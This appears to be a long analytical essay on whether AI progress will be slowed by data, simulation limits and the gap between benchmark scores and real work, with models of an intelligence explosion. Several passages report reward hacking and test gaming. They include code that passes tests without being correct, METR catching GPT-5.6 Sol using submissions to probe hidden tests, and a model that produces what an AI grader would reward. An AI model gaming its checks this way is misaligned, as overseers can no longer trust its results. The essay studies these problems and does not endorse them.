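Reed argues that even a huge improvement in AI systems' ability to learn from few examples, as humans do, is useless if there are no relevant examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) attributes to Bradley a classification of data shortages. An AI company can lack quantity (more of the data it already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (any data at all on a skill). Reed's complaint is about coverage, which more efficient learning does not create by itself.

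A September 2026 essay by Forethought, a research organisation, gives the strongest answer to the combined problem. It distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both games. Similarly, the Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, audio and robot control. Automated researchers in a data centre might therefore develop a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, then use it on jobs that earlier training didn't cover.

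On this view, the missing coverage is easy to supply. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would give the system more than 300 years of experience in that job. Forethought estimates that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

AlphaZero and the Transformer show that a learning method can be general, but neither learned from as little data as a person does. Humans are the only example of learners that are general and need little data. Their existence proves that such a learner is possible, but doesn't show how soon anyone will build one.

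The other difficulty is that 300 years of recordings made in four months cannot follow any project for more than four months. They would show how managers write emails and hold meetings, but not whether a factory the managers approved in the first week made money. In the notation above, recording many people at once increases *m* and leaves *t* unchanged. This hardly matters for bookkeeping, but it may be most of the problem in learning to run a firm. Existing records of past decisions would help, if firms agreed to share them.

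Forethought takes seriously firms' reluctance to share private data, since that data may be what keeps a firm ahead of its rivals. It suggests that an AI company could pay a firm more than the firm's expected future profits, or train a separate model that only that firm may use. Separate models would protect the firm's advantage, but learning would be slower than if many firms pooled their data.

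### Goodhart's law and the limits of simulation

Reed bases his case against simulation on Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose an AI system tries to improve its successor's ability to run restaurants, and judges each attempt by its score in a simulated restaurant. Some of the versions it finds will score well because of mistakes in the simulation.

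This can happen even without cheating. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions and keeps the one that scores highest in the simulator. Assume that real quality and the simulator's errors are independent, follow bell curves, and each have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner will score about 3.5 points above the typical version, but its real quality will be only about 1.8 points higher, so half of the apparent improvement is luck. If training then continues against the same simulator, the system can learn to exploit the errors, and real quality may stop rising.

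Even in coding, a model may find code that passes the tests without being correct, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names as the remaining weakness of verifiable rewards. Reed cites SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software problems, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. He calls the extreme case a Goodhart singularity, in which an isolated AI system's test scores climb towards superintelligence while its usefulness outside the laboratory does not improve.

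Better simulators might let AI systems learn more skills before deployment. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that AI developers may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by having systems generate their own through interaction, both in simulation and in the real world. The best example of learning in simulation is the driving system trained by self-play. But engineers understand how cars move, and other drivers mostly want to reach their destinations without crashing. Nobody has an equally good description of how a patient weighs a side effect or why a customer leaves.

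Ding and Wang predict that real commercial environments will be better than simulation and self-generated data for this kind of training, because outcomes such as whether a payment clears or a shipment arrives are clear-cut. They list experiments that could refute this prediction. Both work at Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces and would benefit if they were right, so the prediction needs an independent test before forecasters give it much weight.

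Reed goes further in his last premise, arguing that even a perfect simulator would lack some information. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises had it first. Millions of people reveal what they want through what they buy, and often they could not have said so beforehand. Until a product is on sale, information about how they will react does not exist, so no amount of intelligence can extract it. Reed compares this to *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He prepares for weeks, but his plans are usually worthless within five minutes of playing real opponents.

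This is good reason to doubt that AI could design a perfect product in isolation, but less reason to doubt that it could match skilled people, who lack the same information. A restaurant owner also guesses what customers want, opens, watches what they order and changes the menu. An AI system would be at a disadvantage only if it guessed worse or needed more attempts to learn. The argument should therefore push back forecasts of superhuman success in markets more than forecasts of AGI.

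### Learning on the job after release

Another reply is that AI does need experience in the world but will get plenty of it. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think human-written data are running out as a source of progress, and that agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the results. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. For everyday goals, they suggest rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results.

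AlphaProof got immediate feedback from a checker, whereas an exam result may take months and measures only part of what a student has learned. Silver and Sutton are more optimistic than Reed about where experience will come from, but they acknowledge that experience in the physical world takes time and say drug trials could naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

Learning skills in deployment requires continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after release. Today's systems can keep written notes between sessions, but Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners who each play once and leave notes for the next, where even the last beginner cannot play, however good the notes are.

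Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" once systems can learn properly on the job. Many copies of a model would do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a shared model. He first described the idea in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, where he said it could happen even if AI systems do not rapidly build smarter successors. In the formula, *m* becomes the number of copies at work, which could be in the millions.

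He doesn't think it would be sudden, though. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, with partial versions appearing earlier. He also expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot but the millionth would rarely see anything new. Diminishing returns also give some support to fast forecasts, because a company may not need a million copies to learn most of consulting.

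Others expected continual learning sooner. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. A year after Amodei's remark, Dwarkesh Podcast still described continual learning as not yet working. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that AI could transform the economy even without it, because people would build their work around what existing models do well.

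Learning in deployment already exists in a narrow form. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. An accepted suggestion earned 0.75 points, a rejected one lost 0.25, and showing nothing earned zero, so showing a suggestion raised the expected score only if its chance of acceptance was above 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

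This is very fast learning in deployment, but almost everything about the task favours it. The user responds within seconds, and a bad suggestion distracts them only for a moment. An AI travel agent that learned from 400 million bookings a day would have to make mistakes that caused an unacceptable number of people to miss their flights. The score also measures whether a programmer pressed a key, which is not quite the same as whether the edit was good.

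If continual learning works for larger tasks, AI companies will have more reason to release their systems early. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 before releasing it to the public in June, which under continual learning would have meant giving up four months of experience. It also predicts that companies will offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, and perhaps withhold the best models from those who refuse. Companies would then get data faster than they do today, when they attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

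### What would count against Narayanan

Narayanan told Cotra that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would be among the observations that count against his claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. The two 2026 experiments on transfer fall well short of that, because verifiers stopped helping on open-ended questions and neither experiment trained on games. He also suggested testing whether a model could learn a language absent from its training data from only a phrasebook. Cotra knew of such an experiment but found it unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent, and Narayanan agreed that fluency was the right standard.

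He would also accept a convincing simulation. He would be most persuaded by an experiment in which researchers develop a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory, and his first example was self-driving. The self-play system meets this condition for learning to drive, but not for showing that a car is safe on real roads. His other examples were planning a wedding and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Success at either would be stronger evidence, because both depend on finding out what a particular person wants.

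The third observation is an agent that shops or plans a wedding reliably but is too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. The software translation and mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues cite partly fit this description, since they require a great deal of computing today. But they come from software and mathematics, the two fields where a program can check the work, and Narayanan was asking about errands, where it can't. For errands, Ding and Wang wrote in 2026 that agents still succeed much less often on long tasks than on single steps, though the evaluations they cite date from 2024.

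In April 2025, Narayanan described a related test. He said it would significantly change his assessment if developers overcame the half-dozen obstacles to a useful personal assistant within one or two years, even for a single application. If a dependable booking agent appears by April 2027, a forecaster should shorten the learning delay she assumes for travel and similar office errands. She should change her estimate for running a firm much less, because a good booking agent wouldn't make the results of a business decision arrive any sooner.

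## Measuring the gap between test scores and real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Forecasters rely on benchmarks because the scores go back years and cover most leading models. But a model that passes a test often fails at the job the test is supposed to represent, so forecasters have to estimate how much scores overstate usefulness today and whether that gap changes as models improve.

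### Reliability and the cost of each nine

Part of the gap arises because the chance of failure compounds over many steps, as in the six-step purchase described earlier. If failures are again independent and the system never retries, a system with 95 percent success per step finishes a 20-step task only about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it finishes about 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 98 percent. A high score on a test of single steps can therefore be misleading about longer tasks. Such a test can also hide fast progress, because a rise from 95 to 99 percent looks minor but more than doubles the share of 20-step tasks the system finishes.

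Engineers count reliability in "nines," with 90 percent as one nine, 99 percent as two and 99.9 percent as three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy estimated that the team got through two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla. By his rule, a team that reaches 90 percent after one year would need three more years of constant effort to reach 99.99 percent.

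Each nine cuts failures tenfold, so the rule describes steady exponential improvement, and more research effort per year would shorten the wait for every nine. How much the rule delays a forecast depends on how many nines the job needs. Cursor's model for suggesting edits was worth using when a programmer would accept one suggestion in four, which is less than one nine, while a driverless car needs many nines. Karpathy's experience comes mainly from driving, where finding the next rare failure takes many miles, and it may not carry over to coding agents that can run a test and try again.

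### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how their reliability falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for the 80 percent horizon. Both horizons measure how difficult the tasks are, and a model often finishes them several times faster than a person would.

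As of 2 September 2026, the newest model on METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. Its 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam put its 80 percent horizon at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the 16-hour figure had alarmed people even though a 50 percent success rate shows very little about reliable work.

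The two horizons allow a rough estimate of how much reliability matters. METR's curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls. With *h* at 16 hours and 80 percent success at four hours, *b* comes out as 1. The curve then gives a 90 percent horizon of about 1.8 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about ten minutes. METR itself does not report a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. The ten minutes are an extrapolation and could be well off.

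On this curve, each extra nine of reliability shortens the task a model can complete about tenfold, and a tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months and the curve keeps its shape, failures on a four-hour task would fall from 20 percent to 2.4 percent in 13 months, then fall tenfold in about another 13 months. On these assumptions, each nine in Karpathy's rule takes roughly a year, so a demanding standard of reliability would delay a fast forecast without necessarily ruling it out.

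METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its test suite, as METR (2026) described it in January, has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. When a model solves most of the hard tasks, too few failures remain to estimate its limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, equivalent to about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

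Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such runs as successes or failures, so a single figure would mean little.

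In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

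Even an accurate time horizon would not apply directly to a job. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or an outside contractor, and an employee who knows the project may do the same work much faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses other differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or agents, mistakes have consequences in few of them, and a program must be able to score them all. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with time horizons of very different lengths, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

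A model's average success rate can also understate its usefulness. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned to recognise the tasks it always completes could delegate them safely, even though its average success rate was near 50 percent.

### Code that passes its tests

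The most direct way to measure the gap is to take work that an automated grader has accepted and show it to the people who would have to use it. METR (2026) did this in March with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, drawn from the benchmark that Reed cites. A model writes a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the twelve projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

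Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68 percent of these. METR used that rate as its baseline, so a model would score 50 percent if maintainers accepted 34 percent of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, in line with the figure Reed gives.

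Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of these faults. The models had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the change. The 24-point gap therefore measures how misleading a raw score is, and it would be smaller at a company whose engineers review AI-written code and send it back for revision.

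Automated tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because a developer wrote them to check one particular solution. Maintainers in METR's study reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the grader had rejected valid work, but that is a small sample.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released by September 2025. Their successors are much better at coding, so applying the 24 points to a 2026 model would require a new test.

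### Freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects that clients once paid for. Its 240 projects come from verified freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects for which they decide a reasonable client would find the AI's version at least as good.

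When the index came out, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder gave 16.1 percent for Fable 5.) These results do not include the GPT-6 models or Fable 5.2, so the best rate may now be higher.

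Better models probably account for only part of the increase. The Center also gave the newer systems stronger tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. These conditions are right for testing what AI can do with good equipment, but they make the change over time harder to interpret.

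The Center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent so that its ratings matched human ratings of four older models, which succeeded on about 3.3 percent of projects overall. The agent then ranked the models correctly but badly overestimated the new ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, more than twice the human figure. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right software to discover this, and today's agents are bad at using such software.

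METR's method does not work on these projects, because success does not fall as projects take people longer. Current models can finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A forecaster who uses a 16-hour horizon in software to predict when AI will do 16-hour design jobs is therefore relying on a link between task length and success that the index does not show.

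The index still leaves out a good deal of ordinary work because it excludes projects that require talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for the result. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two other benchmarks of paid digital work. They expect scores to rise with practical usefulness, but argue that even a high score would not show that AI can do a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined.

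### Trials with people

A randomised trial instead measures whether people get more done when they have AI. Researchers randomly choose who uses it, or on which tasks, so a difference in results is unlikely to be due to better workers or easier tasks.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first such trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it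 had cut their time by 20 percent.

The result never applied to all programmers, because developers who know a project well have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't. It is also out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), while the new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

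METR does not trust these figures, and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and this problem will get worse as the tools improve. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same tasks.

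Surveys avoid the refusals but are open to the errors of memory and judgement that the first trial exposed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. Their median estimate of the change in speed was higher, at a factor of 3. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the trial had been. The upward trend is more believable than any single estimate, provided that people have not become more optimistic in the meantime.

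Far fewer trials have tested physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of virology-related tasks using real cells and liquids in a laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it did not test models released in 2026.

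### More code and more papers

Individuals can work much faster without their organisation producing much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this among software developers, and MIT Sloan summarised their findings in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives one way to read these numbers. If AI made coding 2.8 times faster but the whole release process only 1.3 times faster, about 64 percent of the original time must have gone to work that AI did not speed up, such as review, testing and deciding what to build. This is a rough upper estimate, because the 2.8 comes from the largest effect on activity, a 180 percent increase, and some of the extra activity may be smaller or less valuable changes. The study followed developers' use of AI tools instead of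 testing one model, so the release of a single new model would not invalidate it, but better review and testing agents could reduce the 64 percent.

AI research has a similar gap between doing the work and producing something an expert wants. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models now have successors. Still, the rejections are consistent with METR's November finding that AI-designed evaluations were not useful to its staff. In both cases, the models could carry out technical work but fell short on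 deciding what was worth doing.

Complaints about newer models also fit Reed's argument about Goodhart's law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. These are users' impressions, without a controlled comparison.

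### A fixed discount or a growing one

Let *D* be the benchmark horizon divided by the horizon on real work, both at the same success rate. If *D* stays constant, real work follows the benchmark at a fixed distance, and the delay is

$$\text{delay} = d \times \log_2 D,$$

where *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, even a 32-fold discount adds only 20 months. If real work improves more slowly than the benchmark, *D* grows, and the delay gets longer the more ambitious the event is.

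The table compares the two cases, starting from a benchmark horizon of 16 hours and a real-work horizon of half an hour. The benchmark horizon doubles every four months in both cases, but in the last column the real-work horizon doubles only every eight months.

| Length of task to reach | Benchmark at face value | Fixed discount | Growing discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 13 months | 33 months | 67 months |
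| 1,600 hours (40 working weeks) | 27 months | 47 months | 93 months |

The fixed discount delays the date by 20 months in both rows. The growing discount delays it by 53 months in the first row and 67 in the second, so if the discount grows, a forecaster who added only 20 months to the benchmark date would be years too early.

Naam makes the strongest case that the discount is growing. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about how often AI completes tasks for their own staff. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He finds that the task lengths predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate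 for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026.

His evidence for a large discount is better than his evidence for a growing one. Some of the 33-fold gap is a difference in units, since a specialist may do a task up to ten times faster than the outsiders whose times METR uses. If the full factor of ten applies, a gap of about 3.3-fold remains. The trend covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, they may hand over harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would make the success rate rise slowly even if the models are improving quickly. Steve Newman's GitHub example, discussed earlier, has the same problem.

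METR's maintainer study gives weak evidence that the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the automated grader, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it reversed.

Measuring the gap in percentage points is also misleading, because the gap can grow even when maintainers reject the same share of passing changes. METR found that they reject roughly half. If that share stayed at half while a benchmark score rose from 40 to 80 percent, the gap between the score and the percentage of changes maintainers would accept would grow from 20 points to 40.

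The Remote Labor Index gives mixed evidence. Its automated judge scored older models accurately but gave newer ones scores two to three times too high, so a discount estimated on last year's models may be too small for this year's. But the rate that human judges awarded rose more than sixfold in under eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only benchmark scores are improving and performance on real work is not. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found continuous improvement across a broad range of work, using more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. Its 6,000 tasks were all text-based and suitable for a language model, so they cover the easier kinds of work.

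For software, a large fixed discount on test scores fits the available data about as well as a growing one, so forecasters should give weight to both. A fixed discount is harder to defend for work that depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which leaves no rate of improvement to extrapolate.

Better data could show whether the discount is fixed or growing. Researchers would need to keep a private set of real tasks unchanged for several years and run each new model on it with comparable tools and budgets. An automated grader would score every result, and so would experts who did not know its author. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between the two horizons would stay constant if the discount were fixed and widen if it were growing. In the table's example, *D* would rise from 32 to 128 in 16 months. Researchers could detect that change if they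 knew each value of *D* to within a factor of two, but not with an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

AI companies could do this sooner by rerunning tasks from their own records with each new model, which would remove the effect of staff choosing harder work. Outsiders would still need to see the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence but redacted most of what they found most informative.

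## Checking whether automated AI research can avoid the bottleneck

Forecasters who expect fast change can accept that AI is less useful in most jobs than its test scores suggest, as long as AI research is an exception. AI software researchers do nearly all their work on computers, where they can often test a change quickly and a failed experiment usually harms nobody. AI companies might therefore automate their own research before most other work, then use the much better resulting systems to solve the remaining problems, including how to learn a job from a few examples. On this view, slow learning by today's systems is weak evidence that their successors will learn slowly.

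In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this reply in detail. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They conclude that one is possible, but that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed. Several of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so they know the research firsthand, but their employers have a stake in the answer.

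### How the loop would work

The loop begins when AI systems can do most of the tasks in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, though these extend METR's time horizons far beyond the 16 hours METR can measure reliably.

The company can then run many copies. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing one figure by the other gives

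$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7},$$

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research instead of serving customers.

These automated researchers then look for better algorithms, training data and ways of running experiments. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) distinguish two kinds of result. An efficiency improvement lets the company run more copies on the same chips, and a capability improvement makes each copy better. The company can use the improved systems for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture. The next round of research therefore starts with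 a larger or more capable workforce.

Whether each round goes faster than the last depends on four frictions that Chan and colleagues identify: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Economists summarise this with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, a doubling of software quality also doubles the research workforce, because the developer can run twice as many copies of the AI. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the doubled workforce more than doubles software quality again, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

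Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In the model behind the estimates, once AI does all the research,

$$\text{growth rate of software quality} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta},$$

where *A* is software quality, λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages across the three subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of *A* then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2 to the power 0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current rate, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace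 takes about five weeks.

The result is sensitive to *r*. If *r* were exactly 1, every doubling would take 4.5 months and all nine doublings would take almost three and a half years. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, they would take nearly nine years. The 90 percent intervals for *r* in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that slows down.

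Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the estimates may be biased. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on it. The Transformer, for instance, brings larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Such dependence would make the true *r* lower when computing power is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the true *r* higher. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers, which could bias the result either way.

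Nobody has tested such models at the speeds in question, since economists have checked them against growth of a few percent a year. If the doubling times in the calculation kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, which is impossible. The model may describe the start of an acceleration well, but it cannot show where the acceleration would stop.

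### Experiments as a limit on research

Even millions of capable automated researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on how much this would slow progress as mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might improve these predictions.

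How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard production function with equal weights:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the pace of progress, and all three equal 1 today. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, which means that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero, and the pace can never exceed

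$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

The limit is 2 when ρ is −1 and 2⁵ = 32 when ρ is −0.2. The same formula gives the other columns of the table.

| Exponent ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

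Ten times the labour speeds up research by a factor of two or three in every row, so a company that observes this has learned little about the limit on how much research can speed up. That limit also depends on the weights. If experiments had a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the limit for an exponent of −0.4 would fall from 5.7 to 2.8.

Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue for large speed-ups. They suggest that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that having ten times as many researchers would speed up progress by as much. With an exponent of −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes progress four times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times faster.

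### Erdil and Besiroglu's case, and Forethought's reply

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have also studied returns to research, base much of their case for multi-decade timelines on doubt about a software explosion. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work. He doesn't think existing trends imply that AI will automate everything within two or three years, and he considers an explosion driven by software alone unlikely. He also expects AI agents to be held back by Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with abilities people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, while doing well at things people find hard.

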